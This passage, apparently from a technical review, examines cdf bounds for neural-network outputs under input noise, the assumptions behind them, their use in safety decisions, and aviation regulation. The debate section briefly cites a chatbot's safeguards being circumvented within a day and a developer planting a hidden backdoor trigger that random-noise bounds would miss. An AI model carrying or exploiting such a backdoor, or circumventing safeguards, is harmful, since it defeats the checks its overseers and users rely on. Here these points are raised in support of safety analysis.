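None of these papers compares its method with upper and lower ReLU networks, and Kofnov and colleagues compared theirs only with Monte Carlo simulation and PLT. The methods are hard to rank by their published results because the noise, hardware and stopping rules differ. A good test would be to run each method on the tanh versions of the ACAS Xu networks with the same input density, and record how the gap shrinks over time, both at a single limit and over the whole cdf.

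| Method | What it proves | Main assumptions | Largest or hardest tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU enclosure (Kofnov and colleagues) | Certain bounds on the whole cdf | Bounded input box, monotone activations | Small ReLU networks, up to 3 noisy inputs |
| PV (Boetius and colleagues) | Certain bounds on chosen probabilities | A formula for the probability of a box | 300 neurons with 5 inputs, 10,000 with 4 |
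| Probabilistic hulls (Li and colleagues) | Certain bounds on one probability | Gaussian inputs | 300 neurons with 5 inputs, 100 with 9, and tanh networks |
| PROVEN | Certain but often loose bounds on one probability | Known input noise | Image classifiers with very small noise |
| BaB-prob (Wang and Tsiotras) | Certain bounds in theory, confidence statements in the tests | ReLU for completeness | 10,240 neurons, 3,072 inputs, very small noise |
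| Plain sampling | Confidence statement | Independent draws from the right distribution | Any network that one can run often enough |
| PT-LiRPA (Marzari and colleagues) | Confidence statement for most inputs | Extreme-value assumptions to cover all inputs | Image classifiers |
| Moment matching (Kuang and Lin) | Error rate for smooth averages, no general cdf bound | Gaussian input, smooth activations for the error rate | Deep random networks, a Bayesian network |
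| Mechanistic estimation | No error bound for a particular trained network | Wide layers, random weights | Wide random networks |

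## The assumptions on which the guarantee rests

The cdf bounds of Kofnov and colleagues are guaranteed to hold if the input is chosen purely at random from a known density and always falls inside the box, and if the network has fixed weights and exact arithmetic. If any of these assumptions fails, a correctly computed bound can be wrong for the network in use, and more computation only brings L and U closer to the wrong value.

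### A wrong input distribution

Let P be the input distribution that an engineer assumes and Q the real one. Their total variation distance δ is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of inputs:

δ = max |P(A) − Q(A)|, over all sets A.

For any limit y, the inputs with f(x) ≤ y form one such set. Its probability under P is the assumed cdf, F(y), and its probability under Q is the real cdf, F_Q(y). The two therefore differ by at most δ, which gives

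L(y) − δ ≤ F_Q(y) ≤ U(y) + δ.

The difference can be as large as δ. For example, an engineer might assume standard normal noise for a network with one input whose output rises with that input, when a small sensor bias gives the real noise a mean of 0.1 instead of 0. For these two distributions, δ is 0.040. If the limit is the network's output at x = 0.05, the assumed cdf there is 0.520 and the real one is 0.480. Bounds of 0.513 and 0.526, which are as tight as the average in the Diabetes experiment, would both be too high, the lower one by 0.033.

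δ is too crude for rare events. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation 10% larger than assumed, and failure means a reading more than 4.75 assumed standard deviations above the mean. The real failure probability is then about eight in a million instead of one in a million, but δ is about 0.046, which is too large to give a useful bound on probabilities this small. A useful guarantee for rare events requires a limit on the ratio of the real density to the assumed one. If that ratio never exceeds 1.2, the real probability of any event is at most 1.2 times the probability under the assumed density.

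### Small samples

In the Diabetes experiment, Kofnov and colleagues added the noise themselves, so they knew its distribution exactly. An engineer who has to infer the distribution of real noise from, say, 73 readings will typically get the standard deviation wrong by about 8%, even if the noise is exactly Gaussian. An error of that size gives a δ of about 0.04, three times the average gap between the bounds.

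The Iris and Wine densities have a similar problem, because each depends on 50 randomly generated replacements for a missing value. With 50 replacements, the share below a given value typically varies by up to 0.07 from one set to the next. In one Wine setting, the average gap between the bounds was only 0.00008, so a new set of replacements could easily move the cdf by hundreds of times that gap.

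If the engineer doesn't know the shape of the distribution, δ is even harder to bound. No finite sample can bound it without assuming the density is smooth, because the real density could have narrow spikes between the sampled values.

Running the network on the recorded inputs avoids the need to assume a density for them. If the 73 readings are independent, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality puts the output's cdf within 0.16 of the observed frequencies with 95% confidence. This band is much wider than the bounds in the Diabetes experiment. But the extra precision of the computed bounds comes from the assumed density, so it is useful only if there are good grounds for that density, such as a sensor's calibration record.

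### Dependence between inputs

The distribution of each input can be right while the joint distribution is badly wrong. Let x₁ and x₂ both be uniform on [0, 1], and let the network compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂). The probability that the output is at most 0.5 depends on how the inputs are related:

- **Independent inputs:** 0.125, the area of a triangle.
- **Equal inputs (x₂ = x₁):** 0.25.
- **Opposite inputs (x₂ = 1 − x₁):** 0, because the output is always 1.
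- **The least favourable case:** 0.5. Here x₂ = 0.5 − x₁ when x₁ is at most 0.5, and x₂ = 1.5 − x₁ otherwise.

The method of Kofnov and colleagues works with a joint density, so it can handle dependence that the engineer knows about. It is dangerous to assume independence just because only the separate distributions are available. Two temperature sensors on the same machine, for example, will usually drift together.

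### Bounds for a whole set of distributions

An engineer who is unsure of the density φ can move its ReLU bounds, φ_low and φ_up, further apart, because the proof of the cdf bounds L and U only requires the real density to lie between them. The resulting L and U hold for every density in that band. A band of 5% on either side of φ makes the gap between L and U up to about 0.1 wider.

*Propagation of Interval Belief Structures and Imprecise Copulas for Neural Network Verification* also allows the dependence between inputs to be unknown. It cuts the range of each input into intervals and gives each interval a lowest and a highest probability. It then uses an imprecise copula, a range of possible dependence structures, to limit the probability of each combination of intervals. The method carries all these limits through the network.

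The number of intervals grows exponentially. With three inputs and ten intervals each, a neuron in the first layer has 1,000 intervals. A neuron in the second layer that adds up ten such neurons has 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰. According to the paper, the method may need a way to merge intervals to stay tractable.

Kishida (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR*, assumes only that the mean and covariance of the inputs are known. The method limits the conditional value-at-risk, which is the average loss over the worst fraction ε of outcomes. If that average is at most 0, the probability of a positive loss is at most ε. Kishida uses semidefinite programming to check that the average is at most 0 for every input distribution with the given mean and covariance.

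An experiment in the same paper shows that a classifier's accuracy can differ between input distributions with the same mean and covariance. Kishida trained a small classifier on images of handwritten digits, then generated inputs from six distributions that all had the mean and covariance of the images labelled "6". The classifier recognised the digit in 100% of the samples from the normal distribution, 97.3% from the power law and 94.3% from Student's t, which has heavier tails. The experiment gives weaker support for the remedy, because Kishida had set ε to 20% and the average margin over the worst 20% of samples from Student's t was still slightly negative.

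The guarantee is also very cautious because it covers every distribution with a given variance. For a single input, an interval must extend 10 standard deviations on either side of the mean to be certain to contain 99% of the probability, whereas 2.6 are enough for a Gaussian. The mean and covariance are themselves usually estimates.

### Drift after deployment

Sensors age and operating conditions change, so a density that was right at approval may be wrong a year later. Total variation is a poor measure of this kind of change. If a digital sensor rounds its readings to the nearest 0.01, no reading moves by more than 0.005, but the distribution of the rounded readings is at total variation distance 1 from any density, because the sensor's finite list of possible values has probability zero under any density.

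The Wasserstein distance suits this case better. It is the smallest average distance one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* (2026) uses it to extend a guarantee about a system's possible states to all distributions within a chosen distance of the sampled one. This adds a term that depends on the ratio of the chosen distance to the size of the deviations the guarantee already tolerates.

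The same idea works for cdf bounds. Suppose that drift moves the inputs by an average distance w, and that f changes by at most λ times the distance between two inputs. By Markov's inequality, the probability that an input moves by more than t is at most w/t. All other inputs change the output by at most λt, so

L(y − λt) − w/t ≤ F_Q(y) ≤ U(y + λt) + w/t for every t > 0.

With λ = 1, w = 0.001 and t = 0.05, the engineer has to shift the limit by 0.05 and widen the bounds by 0.02 on each side. For the digital sensor, no reading moves by more than 0.005, so shifting the limit by 0.005λ is enough.

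These formulas require a limit on the drift. Comparing recent inputs with the assumed distribution can show that the drift has exceeded this limit, but only after there are enough new readings.

### Inputs outside the box

Kofnov and colleagues state that their bounds hold provided the inputs fall within the specified support. Let τ be the probability that an input lies outside the box K. The real cdf then has two parts:

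F(y) = P(f(X) ≤ y and X in K) + P(f(X) ≤ y and X outside K).

The second part lies somewhere between 0 and τ. If the engineer integrates the original density over the box, L and U bound the first part, so

L(y) ≤ F(y) ≤ U(y) + τ.

If the engineer instead rescales the density so that it integrates to 1 on the box, L and U bound the probability given that the input is inside. The first part is then 1 − τ times that probability, and

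(1 − τ)·L(y) ≤ F(y) ≤ (1 − τ)·U(y) + τ.

With three independent Gaussian inputs and a box that extends three standard deviations from the mean in each direction, τ is 0.0081. Lower and upper bounds of 0.920 and 0.933 for the rescaled density become 0.912 and 0.934 for the original one.

A larger box easily solves this problem if the noise is Gaussian. With five inputs, extending the box to 5.6 standard deviations reduces τ to about 10⁻⁷. But τ depends entirely on the tails of the noise distribution, which engineers usually know least about. For one input, a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same variance has a probability of 0.0023 beyond 5.6 standard deviations, more than 100,000 times the Gaussian value.

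Software can also enforce the box. If the system rejects every reading outside the box and switches to a backup, the bounds for the rescaled density apply to all the readings the network receives. Clipping those readings to the nearest allowed value is less convenient, because it puts positive probability on the edges of the box, so the input no longer has a density. The engineer would then have to treat the clipping as an extra layer of the network.

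### Inputs chosen by an adversary

Everything so far assumes that inputs arise by chance. An adversary picks an input because it makes the network fail, and no density describes that choice in advance. The toy neuron exceeds its limit of 1 with probability 1/16 under uniform inputs, but an adversary who can set the inputs to (1, 0) makes it fail every time. The correction for total variation doesn't help, because δ is 1 when an adversary always submits the same input, and the corrected bounds are then 0 and 1.

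Failures can be easy to find even when their probability is low. In a 784-dimensional unit box, with one dimension for each pixel of a small greyscale image, a smaller box with sides of 0.974 has a volume of about 10⁻⁹. Uniform noise would almost never land in the smaller box, although it covers more than 97% of each pixel's range. An adversary can also use the network's gradients to search for failures.

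Protection against an adversary therefore requires worst-case verification. *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming* (2019) notes that the allowed set of inputs in this kind of verification can represent everything an adversary could craft. The upper ReLU network is useful here too, because if its largest output on the box is below the limit, the original network's output is also below the limit for every input in the box, including any that an adversary chooses.

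In a mixed case, an adversary can shift a random reading by at most r, which changes the output by at most λr. Whatever the adversary does, the output therefore stays at or below y with probability at least L(y − λr). This requires λ to be valid for the shifted inputs too, some of which may lie just outside the box.

### Uncertainty about the weights

The method treats the trained weights as fixed. Kofnov and colleagues justify this by saying that, for neural networks, "epistemic uncertainty is of secondary importance to aleatoric uncertainty", meaning that uncertainty about the model matters less than random variation in its inputs. They say this right after citing the universal approximation theorem, perhaps because a large enough network can represent any continuous function.

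Treating the weights as certain is reasonable if the question is how one particular network responds to noise, because the engineer can read that network's weights from a file.

The appeal to the universal approximation theorem is much less convincing if the question is whether to trust the output. The theorem shows that a good network exists, but training may not have found it. The Diabetes network has 1,025 weights and biases, and 70% of the public dataset is only about 310 patients. Many different settings of the weights could fit those patients about equally well and still disagree about new ones. Kofnov and colleagues open their paper by complaining that networks have no internal mechanism for assessing how trustworthy their outputs are on unseen data, and bounds on the effect of input noise don't provide one.

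Suppose an engineer trains the bearing estimator ten times on the same data from different random starting weights. For the same noisy readings, the probability of an estimate below 100 hours might range from 0.01 to 0.30 across the ten networks, even if each network has correct bounds only 0.005 apart. The choice of network could then change the probability by as much as 0.29, far more than the gap between the bounds.

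Training ten networks like this is a practical check. Averaging their lower bounds and their upper bounds separately gives valid bounds for a network picked at random from the group. Neither the average nor the full range covers networks outside the group, and all ten can make the same mistake if the training data are unrepresentative. For safety decisions, uncertainty about the model therefore seems at least as important as input noise, especially with datasets this small.

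### Exact and deployed arithmetic

The enclosure theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but the common 32-bit floating-point format keeps only 24 binary digits, so it can't represent 16,777,217, which is 2²⁴ + 1. Consider the sum

16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216.

In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, computing 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 from left to right gives 0, because the first addition rounds back to 16,777,216. Subtracting the two large numbers first gives 1. In 64-bit arithmetic, either order gives 1. Szász and colleagues use sums like this one to show that the output depends on both the order of operations and the precision.

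The order of summation can change from one run to the next because graphics processors split a long sum among many units and combine the partial results. *TAO* (2025), a protocol for checking neural network computations, attributes varying results in deployed systems to summation order, scheduling and kernel fusion, which merges several operations into one.

Rounding the lower end of an interval down and the upper end up guarantees that the interval contains the exact real result, but it may not contain the result that the deployed network computes. If a verifier subtracts the large numbers first, its interval for the sum above is [1, 1]. This interval contains the exact sum but excludes the 0 that a processor working from left to right would return.

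If the verifier follows the same order as the processor, the first addition gives [16,777,216, 16,777,218], and the final interval is [0, 2], which contains both answers. Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic is sound for the running network if the order of operations is fixed and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding rules. This guarantee fails when the order is unknown or varies. The verifier would then need to find an order that produces the most extreme result, which Szász and colleagues suspect is NP-hard. They misled existing verifiers with networks that exploit this gap.

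Rounding usually has a tiny effect on ordinary networks. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, searched for false certificates on three normally trained 32-bit image classifiers. At the standard noise levels, Murray found no test image whose certificate was false because of rounding. There were false certificates for other images, but only for input changes of about two millionths or less.

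A limit on the rounding error is enough to repair the cdf bounds. Suppose the running network's output is always within ρ of the exact output, for every input in the box and every possible order of operations. If the running output is at most y, the exact output is at most y + ρ, so the running network's cdf lies between

L(y − ρ) and U(y + ρ).

In the tanh example, the output density near the limit is at most about 1.78, so a rounding error of 0.00001 would change the probability by less than 0.00002. The refined bounds are 0.012 apart. If the output distribution has an atom at the limit, the change can be much larger, because rounding may move the whole atom across the limit.

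Murray shows how to compute such a ρ. In a 32-bit sum of n products, the rounding error is at most about n/2²⁴ times the sum of the products' absolute values, whatever order they are added in. Each layer passes on the errors of the previous one and adds its own. Allowing for rounding in this way reduced the share of test images that were both correctly classified and certified. The share fell from 95.4% to 95.2% on handwritten digits, but from 36% to 17% on CIFAR-10. Measuring the actual rounding errors against a 64-bit version before deployment raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 27.5%.

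The theory covers only activations that a computer can evaluate without rounding, such as ReLU. It excludes tanh and the other smooth activations that need the upper and lower ReLU networks. Murray expects that including them would add one term to the bound. The theory also excludes fused operations and special hardware.

One could instead verify the program code itself, including its floating-point operations. In the tests reported in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), the best run that gave no wrong answers settled only 162 of 912 cases. The floating-point approximation theorem of Hwang and colleagues doesn't help, because it does not bound the rounding error of a given network.

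The software that computes L and U also rounds, and it may add up millions of small integrals. Outward rounding fully solves this part of the problem, since the target is an exact number and the order of addition doesn't matter.

Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as an alternative for the network itself. It stores every number as a whole multiple of a small unit, such as 0.001. Additions are exact unless a number becomes too large for the format, so their order makes no difference. Only multiplications round, each by at most half a unit. With a unit of 0.001, a sum of 32 products is therefore off by at most 0.016, and a finer unit reduces this error in proportion. Converting a network to fixed-point arithmetic changes its outputs slightly, so the engineer has to test its accuracy again.

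## Using bounded probabilities in a safety decision

If all these assumptions hold, L and U enclose the output cdf of the network in use. When failure means an output Y above a limit t, the failure probability then lies between 1 − U(t) and 1 − L(t).

### Accept, reject or keep computing

A simple rule is to accept the network if its failure probability is at most p. The bounds lead to one of three outcomes:

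- **Proved acceptable:** 1 − L(t) is at most p.
- **Proved unacceptable:** 1 − U(t) is greater than p.
- **Undecided:** 1 − U(t) is at most p, but 1 − L(t) is greater.

The same rule works with any sound bounds on a failure probability. After an hour of computation, Boetius and colleagues had bounds on how often three ACAS Xu networks violate a safety rule. With p = 1.5%, they give one case of each outcome:

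| Network | Bounds on the violation rate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 4,9 | 0.08% to 0.29% | Proved acceptable |
| 5,8 | 1.97% to 2.57% | Proved unacceptable |
| 4,3 | 1.12% to 1.75% | Undecided |

The exact rate for network 4,3 is 1.43%, so it does meet the target, but the bounds don't yet prove it.

More computation often settles such cases. In the tanh example with uniform inputs, if an output above 0.5 counts as a failure, using one segment per neuron bounds the failure probability between about 0.036 and 0.065, so a target of p = 0.06 is undecided. Splitting each segment in half narrows the range to between 0.043 and 0.058, which proves the network acceptable. A target of 0.05 would still be undecided, but since the true value is 0.052, further refinement would eventually prove the network unacceptable.

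If time runs out before the bounds show whether the network meets the target, the decision maker has to reject it to be certain that every accepted network meets the target. Loose bounds can therefore lead to the rejection of a network that meets the target. If the target is a failure probability of at most p and the bounds are g apart, a network is sure to pass only if its true failure probability is at most p − g. With p = 0.01 and a gap of 0.013, the average in the Diabetes experiment, even a network that never fails might not pass.

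Accepting a network under this rule requires only L, and therefore only the upper ReLU network. The lower ReLU network is useful for proving that a network is unacceptable, which avoids further attempts to prove it acceptable.

The target p can come from a comparison of costs. If a failure costs €1 million and a manual check that prevents it costs €500, skipping the check saves money on average when the failure probability is below 0.0005. Sometimes the requirement combines several probabilities, as in the fairness rule for hiring networks. Suppose a network accepts between 30% and 33% of disadvantaged applicants and between 36% and 38% of advantaged ones. The ratio of the two rates is between 0.30/0.38 = 0.79 and 0.33/0.36 = 0.92, so these bounds are too loose to show whether the network meets a required ratio of 0.8.

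### Proving that failures are rare

Many safety targets are far smaller than 1.5%. Suppose the target is 10⁻⁶ and the true failure probability is 5·10⁻⁷, half of what the target allows. If the input density is known exactly, L(t) is at least F(t − ε), as shown earlier, so the computed failure probability is at most

P(Y > t − ε) = P(Y > t) + P(t − ε < Y ≤ t).

If the output density is at most M between t − ε and t, the last term is at most εM. To guarantee that the total stays within the target, the tolerance must satisfy

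ε ≤ 5·10⁻⁷ / M.

With M = 1, ε can be at most 5·10⁻⁷. In the earlier network with three tanh layers, a neuron whose sum ranges from −3 to 3 needed 118 segments for a tolerance of 0.01. It needs about 16,400 for a tolerance of 5·10⁻⁷, which multiplies the estimated number of linear regions by about 20,000 for two inputs and about 57 billion for five.

However, M is often much smaller than 1 near a limit that the output rarely exceeds. If the output is roughly Gaussian, the probability of exceeding the limit doubles from 5·10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ when the limit drops by 0.14 standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 0.1, a tolerance of 0.014 is enough, which takes about 100 segments per neuron. The hard cases are those with many outputs just below the limit, for example because a tanh neuron is close to its maximum.

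The error in the input density can be a bigger problem. If φ_low is 1% below the true density everywhere, Kofnov and colleagues' formula loses 1% of the probability of safe outputs. The upper bound on the failure probability, 1 − L(t), is then at least 0.01, however accurate the ReLU networks are. Keeping this loss below 5·10⁻⁷ would require φ_low to be accurate to five parts in ten million.

It is much better to bound the failures directly, by integrating φ_up over the inputs with f_up(x) > t. A 20% error in the density then makes the result only 20% too high. For example:

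- The true failure probability inside the input box is 5·10⁻⁷.
- The gap between the networks adds 2·10⁻⁷, for a total of 7·10⁻⁷.
- A density bound that is 20% too high raises this to 8.4·10⁻⁷.
- Inputs outside the box add at most 10⁻⁷, if the box is large enough.

The final bound is 9.4·10⁻⁷, just within the target of 10⁻⁶. The box must be larger than usual, because the 99.999% region of Li and colleagues can leave out a probability of almost 10⁻⁵, ten times the target.

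The published gaps are all far wider than this target allows. The smallest average gap that Kofnov and colleagues report is 0.00008, which is 160 times the available margin of 5·10⁻⁷, and most of their gaps are more than a hundred times wider than that. These are averages over the whole output range, so the gaps in the tails may be much smaller. For a small ReLU network with one or two noisy inputs, the direct calculation could probably prove a target of 10⁻⁶ today, because only the density and the box add error. Sampling is also difficult at this level. Reaching 95% confidence takes three million runs without a failure, and a network with a true failure probability of 5·10⁻⁷ has only a 22% chance of achieving that.

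### Outputs are not outcomes

A bound on a network's output is useful for safety only if the output is linked to the harm. Softmax scores are easy to misread because they are positive and add up to 1, but they are not necessarily the probabilities of being right. Suppose a classifier gives its chosen class a score of at least 0.9 on every input but is wrong on 30% of inputs. A sound method would correctly find that the score is at least 0.9 with probability 1, but only a comparison with correct answers can reveal the error rate. Stability under noise has the same limitation. If a network misclassifies a flower and gives the same answer for 99% of noisy versions of the image, it is wrong on at least 99% of them.

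In the bearing example, engineers could link the network's estimate to a real hazard by inspecting used bearings. Suppose they find that one bearing had only 40 hours left when they removed it. They can then bound the network's estimate for noisy versions of that bearing's last readings. The probability that the estimate exceeds 100 hours and the planner leaves a nearly worn-out bearing in service is at most 1 − L(100). This bound describes a real hazard only if the engineers know the bearing's true condition.

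*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) distinguishes requirements on a system's outputs from requirements on outcomes in the world. Verifying an outcome requires a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. For example, a controller might keep an aircraft's heading within 1° of the right one, but at 70 metres per second, a constant error of 1° puts the aircraft 73 metres off course after a minute. Bounding its position would require a model of the aircraft's motion, the wind and any later corrections.

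The probability of harm can be split into two parts:

P(harm) ≤ P(bad output) + P(harm despite an acceptable output).

The cdf bounds limit only the first part. If the second part is about 0.001, reducing the first from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ makes almost no difference to safety, and the effort would be more useful elsewhere.

### One patient or the whole population

In the Diabetes experiment, each pair of bounds describes how noise affects the prediction for one of 73 patients. A hospital would also want to know the average risk across its future patients.

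Suppose a failure is a prediction above some limit, and the upper bounds on its probability average 0.02 over the 73 patients. If these patients are a random sample, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that the average risk in the population is at most 0.02 + 0.14 = 0.16. This population bound is weak and, unlike the bounds for individual patients, does not hold with certainty. Reducing the added margin from 0.14 to 0.01 would take about 15,000 patients.

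The engineer could instead put a density on the whole patient population and compute a single cdf. All ten features would then vary, which brings the estimated number of linear regions for this small network to about 84 billion. The engineer would also have to know how the features are jointly distributed among patients, which is much harder than describing the noise in one measurement.

A low average failure probability can hide a serious risk to a few people. An average of 0.02 could mean a 2% risk for every patient, or certain failure for one patient in 50. A safety decision may therefore need to limit both the average risk and the risk in each case.

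### Decisions that change the next input

Small risks add up when a system makes many decisions. If each decision fails with probability at most p, whatever happened before, the probability that n decisions all succeed is at least

(1 − p)ⁿ.

At one decision per second, ten hours of operation involve 36,000 decisions. With p = 10⁻⁶, the upper bound on the probability of at least one failure is then about 3.5%.

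This formula requires the bound to hold for the inputs the system receives at each step. In a control system, each output helps determine the next input, so a bound for the starting distribution may soon be wrong. Suppose each decision adds an independent Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 0.1 to a vehicle's position, nothing corrects these errors, and a position more than 0.5 from the centre line is a failure. After one decision, the failure probability is 5.7·10⁻⁷. After 25 decisions, the accumulated error has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the probability of being outside the limit is 0.32. Multiplying the one-decision probability by 25 gives only about 0.000014.

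One remedy is to find a set of safe states and prove that, from every state in the set, the next state is also in it with probability at least 1 − p. The formula then holds for as long as the model of the system remains valid. The probability bound must hold from every state, not just on average, because the system may spend most of its time in the worst states.

Another approach is to join several copies of the network and a model of the system into one large network that covers many steps. Its input includes the starting state and the noise at every step. Listing linear regions becomes impractical above about eight inputs, and a system with two state variables and one noise value per step has 12 inputs over ten steps. A general method for repeated decisions would therefore need to avoid listing the regions.

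People also react to the system. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of drivers who get used to autonomous vehicles and then drive more aggressively around them. They recommend assuming that the input distribution will shift, particularly because powerful AI systems are likely to create new situations themselves.

### What aviation regulators ask for

Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning in aviation, published in March 2024, covers systems that assist people or act under human oversight. It refers throughout to the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a component should work.

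Several of its requests match what cdf bounds provide:

| Requested evidence | Contribution of a cdf bound |
|---|---|
| A conservative estimate of the probability of each failure mode, where the safety assessment is quantitative | An upper bound on the probability of a bad output, for a known input density |
| Stability under sensor noise across the whole operational design domain | Bounds around chosen operating points, or over the whole domain if there are very few inputs |
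| Limits on the difference between errors in development and in operation | None, because the calculation doesn't use the correct answers |
| Proof that conversion to the deployed software preserves the model's properties | A new calculation for the converted network, with an allowance for rounding |
| Monitoring for inputs outside the domain and for distribution shift | A definite input box and density against which to check new readings |

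The request about errors in operation is difficult to meet by any method. EASA gives a standard formula for the gap between the error on N training examples and the expected error in operation. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is less than

√[(d·ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N],

where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how complex the family of models is. With d = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and 100,000 examples, the limit on the gap is 0.23. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 125 million examples. The guidance acknowledges that such limits are often too loose for neural networks, and suggests a large separate test set instead.

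A cdf bound would probably count as partial evidence, mainly on sensor noise. The applicant would still have to justify the input density and show how a bad output leads to a failure of the aircraft or service. EASA calls formal methods a promising way to show robustness, but says they "appear to be limited to local evaluations". The published cdf experiments are also local. The earlier ForMuLA project, by EASA and Collins Aerospace, found that formal methods could support several certification objectives, but that the tools needed to scale better.

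For now, the guidance excludes learned components at the two strictest development assurance levels, A and B. A proof that failure is very rare would be most valuable for functions at these levels, but the exclusion suggests that regulators don't yet consider any available evidence sufficient.

Safety engineers often use two redundant components to reduce risk, and cdf bounds could help check whether this works. If two networks each fail with probability 0.001 and their failures are independent, the probability that both fail is 10⁻⁶. If the same noisy inputs cause both failures, that probability is still 0.001. EASA asks applicants to check that components meant to be independent have uncorrelated errors. If two networks share an input and fail when their outputs exceed t, both fail exactly when the smaller output exceeds t. ReLUs can compute the minimum of the two upper networks, so a single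 calculation bounds the probability that both fail.

The rules are still changing. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the EU's AI Act. According to an agency statement quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the proposal initially limits how critical an AI system's function may be and prevents continuous learning in safety-related systems. The ban on continuous learning suits cdf bounds, which apply only to fixed weights. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems.

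In a September paper for aviation authorities, EASA (2026) recommended asking applicants how their evidence relates to the safety assessment and whether it covers abnormal conditions and edge cases. It also recommended matching the scrutiny of an AI-based tool to how much people rely on it. If a maintenance organisation independently checks every bearing estimate, the estimator may not need formal qualification as a tool. If planners act on the estimates without such a check, the estimator should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

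ISO 26262 is the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles. Dalrymple and colleagues list it among standards based on safety integrity levels, which demand more rigorous evidence for riskier functions. The standard sets numerical failure targets for random hardware faults and addresses software faults mainly through requirements on how the software is developed. The probability that a fixed network responds badly to random sensor noise does not fit neatly into either category. It could support a safety argument for a vehicle, but would not satisfy the standard by itself.

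Kofnov and colleagues report no use of the ReLU enclosure in a deployed system, and no regulator is known to have accepted it as evidence. The bearing estimator is the closest industrial example, but the ForMuLA project, which analysed it, ended before Kofnov and colleagues published their method.

### The debate over quantitative guarantees

Dalrymple and colleagues propose that safety-critical AI systems should come with quantitative guarantees, based on a world model, a formal safety requirement and a verifier that proves the system meets the requirement in that model. The proof may be a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation. The cdf bounds are a limited version of this, in which the input density serves as the world model and the requirement is a limit on one output.

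Their main argument is that tests can miss serious failures. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got around its safeguards within a day. A developer could even plant a hidden behaviour that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing its trigger. They add that numerical guarantees would let society set a clear limit on risk, such as a maximum number of accidents per year. They compare this with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later helped reduce the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

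The argument against relying on tests is convincing when someone deliberately hides a failure or searches for one. But cdf bounds don't solve that problem, because a network with a hidden trigger that random noise produces with probability 10⁻¹² would meet almost any probabilistic requirement.

The comparison with testing also depends on how well one interprets the tests. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a vehicle that drives a million miles without intervention probably fails less than once per million miles. This conclusion is too optimistic, because a vehicle that averages one failure per million miles would still pass the test 37% of the time. Careful statistics can correct this error, so the error alone isn't an argument for formal proof.

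In reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately, Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most e at each step, a requirement proved for n steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − e)ⁿ. The guarantee then accounts for model error, but it can be very weak. With e = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 37%.

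They also argue that an AI system powerful enough to carry out dangerous plans reliably would need an accurate picture of the world, so accurate models must be possible. This reply seems weaker because people might be unable to inspect the system's own model, and errors in a system's model can cause accidents.

Their most persuasive reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit. For cdf bounds, an engineer can examine the input density, compare it with sensor records and calculate how the bounds would change if it were wrong. A decision maker may still remember the proved bound without the density it depends on. Reporting the two together, with the effect of plausible errors in the density, would reduce this risk.

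Another objection is that many safety requirements are hard to define formally. A requirement such as "the estimate exceeds 100 hours" is easy to write down, but harmful advice from a chatbot is much harder to define because the harm may depend on many facts about the user and the world. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using simpler substitutes, several requirements at once or learned definitions of human concepts. A learned definition depends on another network, which may itself be wrong. The case for guarantees is therefore much stronger for sensors and controllers with clear physical limits than for general-purpose assistants.

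### The distance to language models

The ReLU enclosure is far from usable on current language models. The Diabetes network has 56 hidden neurons and one noisy input in each test, while a large language model has billions of weights and reads long sequences of tokens (words or parts of words). With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. These prompts are discrete, so they have no density on an input box. Representing each token by a vector of 4,096 numbers would give a continuous space with about four million dimensions, but almost all points in it correspond to no text. The model also multiplies internal values and applies softmax repeatedly, which would quickly make the construction's intermediate ranges too wide. Each generated token becomes part of the next input, and no fixed distribution describes how users choose prompts. Even with faster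 hardware, one would first have to define a meaningful input distribution and a formal test for harmful text.
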